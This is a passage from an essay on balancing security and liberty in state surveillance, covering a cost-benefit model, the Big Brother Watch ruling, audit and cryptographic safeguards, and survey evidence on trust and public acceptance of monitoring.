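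A brief period of abuse can also do terrible harm, which removing the government responsible would stop but not undo. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of its people.

Legal limits may even make monitoring more effective. *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (Dragu and Polborn, 2021) uses game theory to study a government whose voters demand more security. In the model, this pressure can leave people less secure if the government is free to choose any policy, but it makes them more secure if there is an explicit legal limit on counter-terrorism. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that elections work better as a safeguard when there is also a law that an anxious majority can't simply ignore.

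### What might *q* be in practice?

Nobody has a reliable figure for *q*, but political scientists have estimated how often democracies break down. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, studied past breakdowns and found that rich, growing countries with a long history of democracy were the least likely to fail. He estimated the yearly chance of a breakdown in a country like the United States at 0.04% using one database's definition of democracy, 0.07% using V-Dem's and 0.6% using the ratings of Freedom House, an organization that measures political rights and civil liberties.

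If these figures were values of *q*, the best level of monitoring would depend on the choice of database. With a *p* of 0.1%, it would be 1 on the lowest estimate and about 0.32 on the highest. The estimated risk also changes over time. On V-Dem's ratings, it reached 1 in 8 for the United States during the 1930s, though American democracy survived.

Treisman's figures are probably too low for ordinary abuses, because a monitor can abuse its powers without bringing down a democracy, as the FBI did with COINTELPRO while the United States went on holding elections. The figures may be a better guide to the chance that a tyrant will take over the monitor, but even there they are not very reassuring. Treisman calculates that Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, which puts Germany's risk at roughly 5% a year. If the yearly risk of catastrophe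 had been 1%, full monitoring in Germany would have come close to breaking even in the model. The Nazis took power the next year, and a loss of 200 units is clearly too small for a monitor under their control.

### If the abuse became permanent

The worst abuse would be permanent capture, in which the people who control the monitor use it to stop anyone from ever taking it from them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses a definition of existential risk that covers inescapable dystopias as well as human extinction. By that definition, the loss from permanent capture approaches *L*.

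Suppose every abuse under full monitoring led to permanent capture and caused a loss of 1,000 units instead of 200. With a *p* of 0.1%, full monitoring would then be better than none only if *q* were below 0.09%. If we ignore the small loss of privacy, this means permanent capture must be less likely each year than the catastrophe that the monitoring would prevent. If only one abuse in ten became permanent, the average loss per abuse would be 280 units, and *q* would have to be below about 0.32%.

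The available estimates of this risk are rough. 80,000 Hours estimates a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible over roughly the next century, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. These multiply to about 0.3%, or 0.003% a year. In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand, which averages about 0.005% a year.

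Both figures are far below 0.09%, but they describe a world in which nobody has yet built a worldwide monitor. Caplan's estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, but 25% if it falls to one. 80,000 Hours explain that totalitarian regimes have ended because of foreign enemies, resistance at home or trouble after a leader's death. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and full monitoring would make resistance much harder. 80,000 Hours worry that a dictator could also prevent trouble after their death by leaving an AI system in control.

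Even Caplan's 25% averages only about 0.03% a year. If that estimate is right, full monitoring could still be worthwhile when the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, though not when it is below about 0.04%. The risk of capture therefore does not always rule out full monitoring. But Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that then turns totalitarian. If so, overestimating *p* would make people accept too much monitoring and also make capture more likely.

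### When people are wrong about the monitor

Citizens have to decide based on their estimate of *q*, but the consequences depend on its actual value. Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) compares people's trust in governments with how competent, honest and impartial those governments are. She treats both too much trust and too little as errors of judgement, and concludes from surveys in more than 100 societies that people commonly underestimate the risks of trusting too much.

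The table applies her distinction to monitors with a *q* of 0.1% or 1% and a *p* of 0.1%. In each case the citizens choose the level of monitoring that would be best if their belief were true.

| Case | Believed *q* | Actual *q* | Level accepted | Net benefit | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.70 | none |
| Misplaced trust | 0.1% | 1% | 1 | −1.10 | 1.45 |
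| Warranted distrust | 1% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.35 | none |
| Misplaced distrust | 1% | 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

People who wrongly trust a monitor have little reason to pay for inspectors or listen to whistleblowers, so any abuse is likely to last longer. People who wrongly distrust a monitor turn down safe protection, and some of them may die in a disaster that a good monitor would have prevented. If they can't refuse monitoring but find ways to evade it, they may lose privacy without gaining much protection.

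In this example, the loss from misplaced trust is almost six times the loss from misplaced distrust. Someone who thought the two values of *q* equally likely should accept a monitoring level of about 0.34, which is much closer to the cautious choice than to full monitoring. The ratio depends on *p* and *q*, however. If *p* were 1% and *q* were either 0.1% or 5%, the loss would be 4.8 from misplaced trust and 3.5 from misplaced distrust. Assuming the worst about the monitor becomes less safe as the danger grows.

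People who rightly trust the monitor may stop checking it, and then *q* can rise unnoticed. Sætra mentions the Nordic countries, where high trust makes people less sceptical of the government's use of health data, and suggests that people who trust their government may need to be the most wary.

Citizens can correct these mistakes only if they can find out how the monitor behaves. According to a review of Norris's book, *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), people's trust roughly follows the quality of their government in open societies but has no significant connection to it in closed ones. The reviewer objects to calling people in closed societies credulous when the state controls all the news they get.

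Even in an open society, secrecy can keep citizens from judging how much monitoring to accept. Sagar argues in *Who Holds the Balance* that state secrecy lets officials override the safeguards meant to balance security and liberty. He thinks people may discover the right balance only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then if the government refuses to release the records.

### Are the curves the right shape?

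Sætra denies the formula's assumption that more monitoring always prevents more disasters. He argues that people need some security before liberty and privacy are worth much to them, but that a state that keeps pursuing security alone will eventually destroy all three. People with no privacy have trouble organizing peaceful opposition, so some of them may turn to violence, which would reduce security.

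To represent this in the model, suppose the share of the risk prevented is √*m* − 0.4*m*² instead of √*m*. Prevention then peaks at 64% when *m* is about 0.73 and falls to 60% at full monitoring. With a *p* of 0.1%, the best level of monitoring is 0.65 even for a monitor that never abuses its powers, and for one with a *q* of 0.1% it falls from 1 to about 0.5. The 0.4 is arbitrary, but if Sætra is right about the shape of the curve, the original model's best levels are too high, particularly for trustworthy monitors.

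How much the curve bends probably depends on the threat. Sætra notes that repression can provoke terrorists in a way that public-health measures can't provoke a disease, so his argument applies more strongly to monitoring aimed at attackers than at a natural epidemic.

Game theory gives another reason to doubt that the curve always rises. Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, modelled an anti-terrorist agency and a terrorist organization that respond to each other. In this model, weaker privacy protections do not necessarily reduce the chance of an attack, but the agency always wants less privacy, even when this makes people less safe. Its requests are therefore poor evidence of how much monitoring is useful.

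The curve may be different for Bostrom's pathogen, because the monitor has to stop it every time. If monitoring prevents nothing until it is complete, a compromise at 0.23 or 0.39 makes no sense. With a *p* of 0.1%, citizens should accept full monitoring if *q* is below 0.45% and otherwise refuse any monitoring. But where attackers have to pass through a bottleneck, a low level of monitoring may provide most of the protection.

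The assumption that the harm from lost privacy rises in a straight line is also doubtful. The term 0.1*m* treats every extra bit of monitoring as equally harmful, whether it is a log of fertilizer sales or a microphone in the last private room. Sætra thinks people need some space in which to develop their own ideas and character. He would demand a much stronger reason for further monitoring where people already have little privacy, and also where they are already secure. The model accounts for existing security, because a lower *p* reduces the best level of monitoring, but it doesn't account for how little privacy people have left. It would be more realistic if the harm rose steeply as *m* approached 1.

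### What the model leaves out

The model does not account for rights. Under it, monitoring is acceptable whenever the expected benefit to everyone else exceeds the total harm to the people the monitor wrongs. Someone who thinks the state must never read a journalist's messages to her sources would first rule out any monitoring that does so, then use the model only to choose among the remaining options.

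The model also treats the monitor's power as harmful only when it is abused. Sætra discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, under which a person is unfree if someone has arbitrary power over her, even if he never uses it. On this view, citizens under an unchecked monitor are worse off even in years when it behaves well. Political infrastructure would then reduce this harm as well as the expected loss from abuse, because it would make the monitor's power less arbitrary.

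**Unequal burdens** don't show in the totals. A *q* of 0.1% for the whole country might be 0.01% for most people and 1% for a minority whose leaders the police dislike. Full monitoring could then be the best choice for the majority but a bad one for the minority, even if everyone used the same formula.

The model holds *q* fixed as monitoring increases. In practice, people have more reason to seize control of a more powerful monitor, and such a monitor may also be better at silencing the journalists and judges who hold it to account. If *q* rises with *m*, the best level of monitoring is lower than the level in the table.

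The last omission is **deep uncertainty** about *p* and *q*: people disagree widely about them and have no good way to settle the matter. Suppose a citizen has heard three estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophe, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and gives them equal weight. Their average is 0.37%, so she should prefer full monitoring to none if *q* is below 1.8%. If she drops the highest estimate, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. Her choice can therefore depend heavily on the most alarming estimate, which may well come from a security agency. On Dragu's analysis, such an agency has the expertise to sway policy and will always want less privacy.

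## What makes a monitor trustworthy, and how could citizens tell?

A monitor can follow every rule and still do serious wrong if the rules are bad. Königs considers this a serious and underrated danger of surveillance by democracies. Governments use monitoring mainly to enforce laws, and they may have no right to enforce some of them. He quotes Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed secret American and British surveillance programmes in 2013. Snowden described a future in which computers punish every breach of the rules about keeping pets or running a business from home. He thought this would be intolerable, because "extreme justice can turn out to be extreme injustice".

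### When the law is the problem

The most obvious of Königs's three reasons to worry about this even in an established democracy is that democracies decay and, as Bostrom also warns, may leave their monitoring systems to worse governments. Another is that files on people's political views make it easier to set up a tyranny. A tyrant might build a monitoring system anyway, but he couldn't use it to record who attended opposition meetings before he took power. Old records are therefore more dangerous to leave behind than the system itself, and a decent government can reduce the danger by deleting them on schedule.

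A democracy can also attach a cruel punishment to a reasonable law. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Königs cites, says that a law punishing people by boiling them in oil would be illegitimate even if a parliament had passed it properly. Königs thinks prison is cruel enough to make a law against a nonviolent crime illegitimate too. Many people would disagree, particularly about large frauds, but the argument requires only that some sentences be excessive. Suppose 1,000 people commit an offence that carries a year in prison. If the police catch ten of them, those ten lose ten years of liberty in total. If a monitor helps the police catch 900, the total rises to 900 years, which the legislators who chose the sentence may never have intended.

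Better detection would also allow milder punishments. Among the hundred citizens, authorities who caught every evader instead of one in ten could deter evasion with a tenth of the penalty. But legislators would not have to reduce penalties when detection improved.

Königs's remaining reason is that existing democracies already fall short of what several leading theories of legitimacy require. Pettit, for example, thinks a legitimate state must give all citizens an equal share in controlling the government, and almost no state does. This argument may be too broad, because it would also cast doubt on laws against murder and laws that protect privacy. Königs makes the point cautiously, and he grants that laws against terrorism are legitimate if any laws are. The argument is stronger against the monitoring programmes themselves, since voters can't control a programme that the government has hidden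 from them.

Königs doesn't conclude that all monitoring is wrong, and he accepts that giving it up could have serious drawbacks. His worry about punishment would largely not apply to a monitor that looked only for plots to kill thousands of people, but citizens would still need a way to keep it to that task.

### The European standard

The European Court of Human Rights (2021) set out a detailed legal standard for monitors in Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom. After Snowden's revelations, journalists and campaign groups challenged bulk interception, in which British intelligence agencies tapped selected internet cables. Software discarded much of the traffic and searched the rest using "selectors", such as a person's email address or a complex combination of terms. Analysts could examine only the communications that matched.

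The Court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk to find serious threats, even when they don't suspect anyone in particular. But it held that the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting communications to searching and reading them. It therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". At every stage, someone must assess whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. The Court listed eight matters that national law must define clearly, and tested the British rules against them.

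| What the law must define | The Court's view of the British rules |
|---|---|
| Grounds for interception | Fairly broad, but acceptable if other safeguards compensate |
| Whose communications officials may intercept | Clear enough |
| How officials get approval | Inadequate, because a minister issued the warrants |
| How officials select, examine and use material | Inadequate, because warrant applications left out the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to a person needed no prior internal approval |
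| Precautions when sharing material | Adequate |
| Time limits, storage and deletion | Adequate, though the government should have published the shorter periods it really used |
| Independent supervision | Effective |
| Independent review afterwards | A robust remedy |

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the UK's surveillance system violated the right to private life. Good inspectors and a good tribunal could not make up for the lack of independent approval at the start. According to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the ruling covers only an act passed in 2000, which the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already replaced.

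### Purpose limits and function creep

A limit on purposes stops officials from using a system built to catch terrorists against someone like Jenny Paton, whom a council wrongly suspected of lying about her address. The limit works badly if the purposes are vague. The British act allowed interception in the interests of national security without defining the term. It also allowed interception to prevent or detect serious crime, and a crime could count as serious if a large number of people committed it for a common purpose. This definition might cover a peaceful protest that broke a minor law. Three of the Court's seventeen judges thought the grounds too broad or too unclear.

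Even a clear limit can give way to function creep. Building a system usually costs much more than finding another use for it. A burglary squad could never justify recording every telephone call in the country, but if the records already exist, it can argue that one more search would do little harm. Each new use may look reasonable on its own, yet citizens may end up with a system they would have rejected at the start.

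*25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) describes how this happened in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the government began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. It relied at first on the president's own powers and then, from 2006, on a secret reinterpretation of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had previously allowed only more targeted requests. The government confirmed the programme only after Snowden's disclosures. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the reinterpretation, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

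By then other agencies had taken up mass surveillance. Schneier and Cohn say it is now a routine tool of law enforcement, and that the immigration agency ICE uses it against protesters as well as to enforce immigration law. Königs adds that the Drug Enforcement Administration gained access to a vast database of AT&T's telephone records, and that this access stayed secret until someone uncovered it by accident.

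Much of the information now comes from companies, including firms that run networks of licence-plate cameras. The FBI's director has confirmed that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers. A law that limits what officials may demand doesn't necessarily limit what they may buy, so purpose limits need to cover purchases too.

Some of these systems are new and were never part of the counter-terrorism programmes, so Schneier and Cohn's account is better evidence that a method spread than that any single system outgrew its purpose. A new use isn't always an abuse, and citizens might gladly let detectives search terrorism records to solve a murder. But they agreed to give up their privacy in return for protection from terrorism, and officials should have to ask them again before using the information for anything else. Schneier and Cohn complain that nobody has fully compared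 the costs and benefits of these programmes, so citizens would find it hard to give an informed answer.

### Approval, logs and inspectors

Prior approval is meant to stop a bad search before it happens. An official who wants to read a critic's messages has to give an outsider a reason, and might not try if he has none. The European Court required the outsider to be independent of the government, but not necessarily a judge.

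An independent person approving searches also needs a clear law, because a vague one gives them no clear standard to judge a search against. The three judges made this point in their separate opinion and also objected that the majority would let an agency's own staff approve searches for a named person's communications. They thought a colleague of the person asking could hardly be disinterested. The British and Dutch governments had argued that having to justify selectors in the authorisation would make bulk interception much less effective. The three judges replied that an agency that can't give an independent body convincing reasons shouldn't see the messages, though they accepted that emergencies may need a quicker procedure.

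Logs help deter abuses that officials commit without asking permission, such as when NSA employees spied on their partners. An official is less likely to look up his girlfriend if the system records the search and an auditor may ask about it. In Britain, analysts had to write down why each new selector was necessary and proportionate. But people can write false reasons, and logs don't help if nobody reads them.

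In 2016 inspectors examined 970 British warrants, equal to 32% of the new warrants issued that year. If they had examined a random 32% of all searches and could always recognise an improper one, they would still have missed any single improper search 68% of the time. But if an official had made ten improper searches, the inspectors would have missed all ten only about 2% of the time. Such audits are much better at catching habitual abuse than at catching a single improper search, which may be enough to ruin an opposition candidate.

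Inspectors need access to secrets, because agencies can otherwise hide the evidence. The British inspectors worked for a commissioner who had to have been a senior judge. Officials had to give him any document he needed, and agencies had two months to report what they had done about his recommendations. The Court found his supervision effective. But an inspector may come to see things the way the agency does, or lack the power to enforce his advice. He checks whether officials follow the law, so he offers little protection against the bad laws that worry Königs.

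Citizens also have to take the inspector's word for what he has seen. Even the European Court decided the case without seeing the secret internal rules. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque complained that the government had not told the Court how many selectors it used or how many cables it tapped. He thought the government's argument amounted to "trust us" and that the majority had been too willing to trust it.

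### Remedies and expiry dates

People can't complain about a search they never hear of. Officials could be required to tell them afterwards, but national security exceptions could make that duty almost meaningless. Britain instead lets anyone who believes the intelligence agencies have spied on them apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can see secret documents, cancel warrants, order records destroyed and award compensation. The European Court of Human Rights thought such a system could sometimes protect people better than notification.

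A tribunal can end an abuse that officials would rather continue, and it compensates the victim. But it depends on people suspecting that they were watched. A journalist who writes about spies may well apply, while a shopkeeper who was searched because an analyst confused his name with someone else's probably won't. Of these safeguards, only regular inspections are likely to help him after the search.

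A sunset clause makes a power expire unless legislators renew it, so that an emergency measure doesn't become permanent just because nobody repeals it. Section 702, the American law aimed at foreigners abroad, has one. Individual warrants can work similarly. The British interception warrants lasted three or six months, and officials who wanted to renew them had to explain what the interception had gained so far.

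But renewal can become a habit. In her essay in *Trust and Transparency in an Age of Surveillance* (Viola and Laidler), Lora Anne Viola describes what happened after parts of the Patriot Act expired in 2015. Congress replaced them with the USA Freedom Act, which left telephone records with the companies and required officials to get a court order for the records they wanted. In 2017 the government still collected more than 500 million call records, about three times as many as the year before. By 2019 the NSA had suspended the programme because it was ineffective, yet the administration asked Congress to renew the power permanently in case it became useful later.

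The expiry date at least forced the government to defend the power in public, but it would have done more if the law had required evidence that the programme worked. If the government can renew a power just by warning of future threats, a sunset clause delays a permanent power but does little to prevent one.

### AI in the intelligence agencies

These safeguards mostly assume that a person decides whom to search for and then reads the results. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 3, 2026) suggests that this is changing. It found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyze vast amounts of public and private data. The software can probably map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. The campaign group thinks this may be as significant for surveillance as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s.

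Privacy International looked mainly at the United Kingdom and concluded that the agencies there use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". It also found that when governments regulate AI, they exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules. The group had to rely on leaked documents, public statements and cryptic requests for suppliers, so its account of what the agencies do is partly guesswork. Its finding about the exemptions is firmer because the rules are public.

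AI may create a gap in the European standard. The Court wanted extra checks when an analyst searches for a named person, because that is when the agency singles someone out. But software that ranks millions of people by how suspicious they seem can single someone out before an analyst enters a name. To keep the same protection, an independent body would have to approve the ranking method, and auditors would have to check whom it picks and how often it is wrong.

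### Technology that requires less trust

Automation could also make monitors easier to check. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel compared a police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb with one who uses a sniffer dog. The first officer sees everything in the bag. If the dog is perfectly accurate, it reveals only whether there is a bomb. The bag's owner can also see the dog and hear whether it barks, so it is hard for the officer to lie about the result.

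Garfinkel thinks software could search data and show officials only what they need to see. He points out that software, unlike a police officer, is unlikely to look up an ex-girlfriend. It can also keep reliable logs, and auditors can measure how often it makes mistakes. Accuracy matters because even a low error rate can lead to many needless searches. If a bomb-sniffing dog checks a million bags, one of which contains a bomb, and barks wrongly at one harmless bag in a thousand, the police will open about 1,000 harmless bags to find the bomb.

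Some cryptographic methods let agencies search data without first collecting it in readable form. The FBI's search for the High Country Bandits, who had robbed several banks, shows why this would be useful. The FBI obtained lists of the mobile phones that had been near three of the banks at the time of the robberies and found one phone on all three, which belonged to one of the robbers. But it had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people, and nobody outside the FBI knows whether it kept them.

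Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, show how several agencies could find the one phone without seeing the other numbers. They suggest three agencies, one from each branch of government. The method works roughly like this:

1. A database stores each phone number under three layers of encryption, one for each agency. This encryption is randomized, so the same number looks different on each list and nobody can match the lists yet.
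2. The agencies agree on which lists to compare. Each of them also creates a temporary key for another kind of encryption, which always turns the same number into the same code.
3. One agency removes its own randomized layer from every entry, adds a layer with its temporary key and passes the lists on. It can't read the numbers, because the other agencies' layers still cover them.
4. The other agencies do the same. Every entry now has three layers of the second kind, so a phone that was near all three banks has the same code on all three lists.
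5. The agencies compare the codes. If there are far more matches than they expected, any one of them can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read the results. Otherwise they decrypt only the codes that appear on every list.

In a test with 150,000 entries, the method took ten and a half minutes.

The same team designed a way to trace a suspect's contacts. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three calls out from the suspect takes in about 27,000 people. The agencies send the suspect's encrypted number to the phone company that serves it. The company returns the number encrypted under the agencies' keys, along with the suspect's contacts, each encrypted so that only the contact's phone company can read it. The agencies forward these to the right companies and repeat the process until they reach the distance the warrant allows.

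The warrant also sets a maximum number of contacts. If the suspect calls a popular pizza restaurant, the search includes the restaurant but not all its other customers. The agencies get an encrypted list, which they can compare with other lists to find the few people who appear on all of them. A test that produced 27,338 encrypted numbers took under two minutes. The phone companies respond only to requests that every agency has signed, and each company keeps a list of its customers who were included in the search.

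Segal and colleagues also propose letting agencies keep the details of an investigation secret but requiring them to make public any procedure that involves the private information of people who are not suspects. An attacker would then know how agencies search, but not whom they are searching for. According to Garfinkel, a zero-knowledge proof can show the public that an agency is following an approved procedure even if the procedure's details have to stay secret.

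### What the mathematics cannot guarantee

Segal and colleagues' guarantees depend on the assumptions that the agencies won't all conspire, that the phone companies won't collude with any of them, and that everyone follows the procedure. If one party controls all three branches of government, it can combine the three keys and read everything. The encryption works only while the agencies are really independent of one another, so it doesn't replace political infrastructure.

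The phone companies also still hold the original records. A government that finds the procedure inconvenient could pass a law to demand them, or buy them. And a dishonest official might alter the companies' data to make an innocent person look guilty. Segal and colleagues thought further cryptography could prevent this, but had not yet built it.

Even if everyone follows the procedure, it finds whoever the warrant describes. It could identify the people who attended three opposition rallies as easily as the person who robbed three banks. A match doesn't prove guilt, since the driver of a security van might also have been near all three banks. These methods protect the people who don't match, but they don't make the search itself legitimate.

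They also work better against some dangers than others. Police investigating a series of robberies know which places and times to compare, but a person preparing a first attack alone may leave no such pattern. Tracing contacts could help find the other members of a group before it attacks, but only if the police already suspect one of them. Bostrom's single attacker with a pathogen could escape both searches.

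### Does transparency produce trust?

Viola and Laidler doubt the common assumption that citizens will trust a monitor more if they can see what it does. They argue that trust means relying on someone without checking up on them, so people who can use transparency to check have less need to trust. In experiments they cite, monitoring made it harder for trust to develop. After communism ended, countries such as Poland exposed former informers partly to build confidence in their new institutions, but the exposures reduced it.

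The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 Reith Lectures that transparency can create a "culture of suspicion". She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Her distinction also applies to monitoring. An agency can keep its current targets secret without deceiving anyone, as long as the public knows that it has targets and what rules it must follow. But an agency that denies having a programme, or secretly reinterprets a law, misleads people about what they have agreed to.

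Transparency can lower trust without failing. People who learn that a monitor has abused its powers have good reason to trust it less, and their earlier trust was misplaced.

Viola's more troubling objection is that revealing a programme may not restrain it. Sometimes a government legalises the exposed practice, as she thinks Britain largely did in its 2016 act, although that act also added some checks. Sometimes other countries want to catch up. After Snowden revealed what American agencies could do, some German politicians argued that their own agencies needed stronger powers. Sometimes officials defend a programme because it is under attack. Some intelligence officials said the NSA would probably have dropped its collection of call records if Snowden hadn't exposed it.

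These cases show that disclosure is not enough, but they don't show that secrecy would have been better, because nobody knows how far the programmes would have grown in secret. Once a practice is public, people can challenge it in court. The Big Brother Watch case would probably never have happened without Snowden's disclosures.

To tell whether a monitor deserves trust, citizens need evidence that an untrustworthy monitor would be less likely to produce. An agency's promise to obey the law is poor evidence, since an abusive agency would make the same promise. An inspector's clean report is better evidence, but how much better depends on how often the inspector catches abuse. Suppose a citizen thinks an agency is equally likely to be honest or abusive, and that an honest agency always gets a clean report. If an abusive agency gets one 90% of the time, a clean report lowers her estimate of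 the chance of abuse only from 50% to 47%. If an abusive agency gets one only 20% of the time, the report lowers her estimate to 17%.

A citizen has to judge the inspectors before she can learn much from their reports. She can find out whether they choose which files to read, whether the agency must answer their questions, and whether they have ever published something that embarrassed the government. A report of abuse is harder to interpret, because it shows both that the agency did wrong and that someone caught it. She will learn more from whether anything changes afterwards. If the officials responsible keep their jobs and the same abuse appears in the next year's report, nobody is correcting the problems the inspectors find.

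## Does trust decide what people accept?

Few people read inspectors' reports before forming an opinion of the police. When a pollster asks whether officials should read emails, most people presumably rely on their general impression of the government. Since 2001, researchers in several countries have measured how closely trust in government is related to acceptance of surveillance.

### Fear and trust after September 11

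Political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if this limited constitutional protections. Two-thirds opposed government monitoring of telephone calls and emails, while 54% supported a national identity card.

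Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties. The effect of threat depended on trust in government, and people with less trust were less willing to give up liberties however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing than other Americans to trade civil liberties for security, which fits the history of abuse that gives some minorities reason to distrust the authorities.

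The polling firm Harris repeatedly asked Americans the same questions. In September 2001, 81% favoured closer monitoring of bank and credit-card transactions. Support fell to 72% in 2002 and 67% in early 2003, according to results posted on the mailing list Politech. FacilitiesNet's *Public Perceptions of Likelihood of Future Terrorist Attack Leads to Support* reports 64% in February 2004 and 67% later that year. Meanwhile, the share who were confident that law enforcement would properly use its expanded powers fell from 87% to 77%.

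Trust and acceptance fell together, but fear of another attack was probably fading too. By 2006, according to figures in LawFuel, support for bank monitoring had dropped to 61%, while support for more cameras in public places had risen from 61% in 2003 to 70%. Neither falling trust nor fading fear explains this difference, because either one should have reduced support for both measures.

The wording of a survey question can affect answers more than several years of events. When Pew Research Center asked Americans some time after the attacks about monitoring of *their own* activity, only 26% favoured monitoring of their credit-card purchases, and only 22% would let the government monitor their calls and emails. The Harris question, by contrast, mentioned terrorism and didn't specify whose transactions the authorities would examine. The National Academies, which advise the US government on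 science, borrowed the phrase "rational ambivalence" to describe people who supported surveillance but also worried about civil liberties.

### Support without trust

Trüdinger and Steckermeier (2017), in *Trusting and controlling?*, examined political trust and attitudes to surveillance policies in Germany. Klauser, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg*, cite this study as evidence that both trust in the state and fear of crime or terrorism affect acceptance of surveillance.

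Germans also care about who the targets are. In representative surveys from 2009 and 2011, about two-thirds rejected a rule requiring telecommunications companies to store everyone's telephone and internet connection data, but only about half rejected secret searches of suspects' computers. A computer search reveals far more about a person than a list of connections, but most respondents would not expect the police to search their computers.

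An experiment in four European countries tested this preference directly. Researchers ran it within an online survey in Germany in August 2019 and repeated it in France, Spain and the United Kingdom that December. Everyone read that politicians from the governing parties wanted stricter surveillance laws, including a system to combine communications data with video and facial recognition. The researchers then randomly varied three other pieces of information:

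- whether the measures would affect all citizens or only potential criminals, or nothing about their scope;
- whether independent specialists were still discussing the security of the data or had found it insecure, or nothing about data security;
- how many terrorist attacks and deaths the country had recently suffered, or nothing about attacks.

Respondents rated their support for the laws and their trust in the government on 11-point scales. The first two columns of figures in the table show the share who answered above the midpoint on each scale. The last column is the first figure minus the second, which is the smallest possible share of respondents who supported the laws without tending to trust the government.

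| Country | Supported the laws | Tended to trust the government | Supported without trusting (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 54% | 32% | 22% |
| Spain | 59% | 29% | 30% |
| France | 55% | 26% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 60% | 33% | 27% |

At least a fifth of respondents in each country therefore supported broad new surveillance powers but did not tend to trust the government that wanted them. Trust may make people more likely to accept monitoring, but many accept it without much trust, perhaps because they are afraid or because they trust the police more than politicians.

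Reading about recent attacks raised support by between 0.26 and 0.48 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Learning that the data were insecure lowered support by between 0.19 and 0.37. By convention, an effect below 0.2 is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 means the average person who read about the attacks was more supportive than about 68% of those who did not.

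Learning that the laws would apply only to potential criminals raised support by between 0.21 and 0.36, while learning that they would apply to everyone made almost no difference. This is a problem for the social-contract argument, because respondents did not find monitoring more attractive when everyone had to share it. They preferred a system that would watch other people, much as Chesterman suspected of Americans after 2001. A more generous reading is that they thought targeted monitoring was more proportionate. Many may also have assumed from the start that the system would cover everyone.

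### Which kind of trust?

Trust in "the government" is a crude measure, since people can trust one part of a state and not another. Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb (2021), in *What's in it for us?*, asked instead about the security agencies that use a particular technology. They divided trust into three beliefs, each measured by how far people agreed with a short statement:

- **Benevolence:** the agencies are concerned about citizens' welfare as well as national security.
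- **Competence:** the agencies are good at what they do.
- **Integrity:** the agencies do not abuse their power.

The data come from 12 one-day "citizen summits" held in nine European countries in the spring of 2014. About 200 people attended each summit, and the organizers tried to match the country's mix of ages, sexes and education levels. Participants received a specially written magazine beforehand. On the day, they watched a short film about each technology, discussed it at tables of about eight and answered questions with keypads. They were therefore better informed than most people who answer polls, though perhaps also more interested in the subject.

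Each summit covered two of three technologies. Smart CCTV uses software to recognize things such as licence plates or suspicious behaviour. Phone location tracking follows a person's movements. Deep packet inspection examines the content of internet traffic, usually without the user being able to tell. Participants were least concerned about smart CCTV and most concerned about deep packet inspection.

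Most statistical models of this kind estimate how a factor such as trust affects the average answer. Degli Esposti and colleagues used quantile regression to estimate its effect separately for people who were critical of a technology and people who favoured it. The table lists the beliefs that predicted greater acceptance in each group.

| Technology | Critics | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Smart CCTV | Benevolence | Benevolence, competence |
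| Phone location tracking | Benevolence, competence, integrity | Benevolence, competence |
| Deep packet inspection | Benevolence, competence, integrity | Benevolence, competence |

Benevolence mattered in every case. For the two more intrusive technologies, it also mattered to critics that the agencies would not abuse their power. This seems sensible, because an official can do more harm with someone's messages than with footage of her car. The full model, which also included beliefs about effectiveness and privacy risks, explained a good deal of the variation among critics. Its goodness-of-fit score was between 0.38 and 0.49, where 0 means it explains nothing. The score does not show how much of this was due to trust.

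American results differ somewhat. Robin Guohuibin Li used a nationally representative 2021 survey of 4,679 people to study police use of facial recognition in five situations, including protests. Arizona State University's *Publication Alert on Citizen Perceptions of Facial Recognition Technology Use* says that perceived integrity and ability significantly influenced acceptance. These correspond roughly to the second and third beliefs measured in Europe, but not to benevolence, which was the most consistent there. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the studies covered different technologies and agencies as well as different countries.

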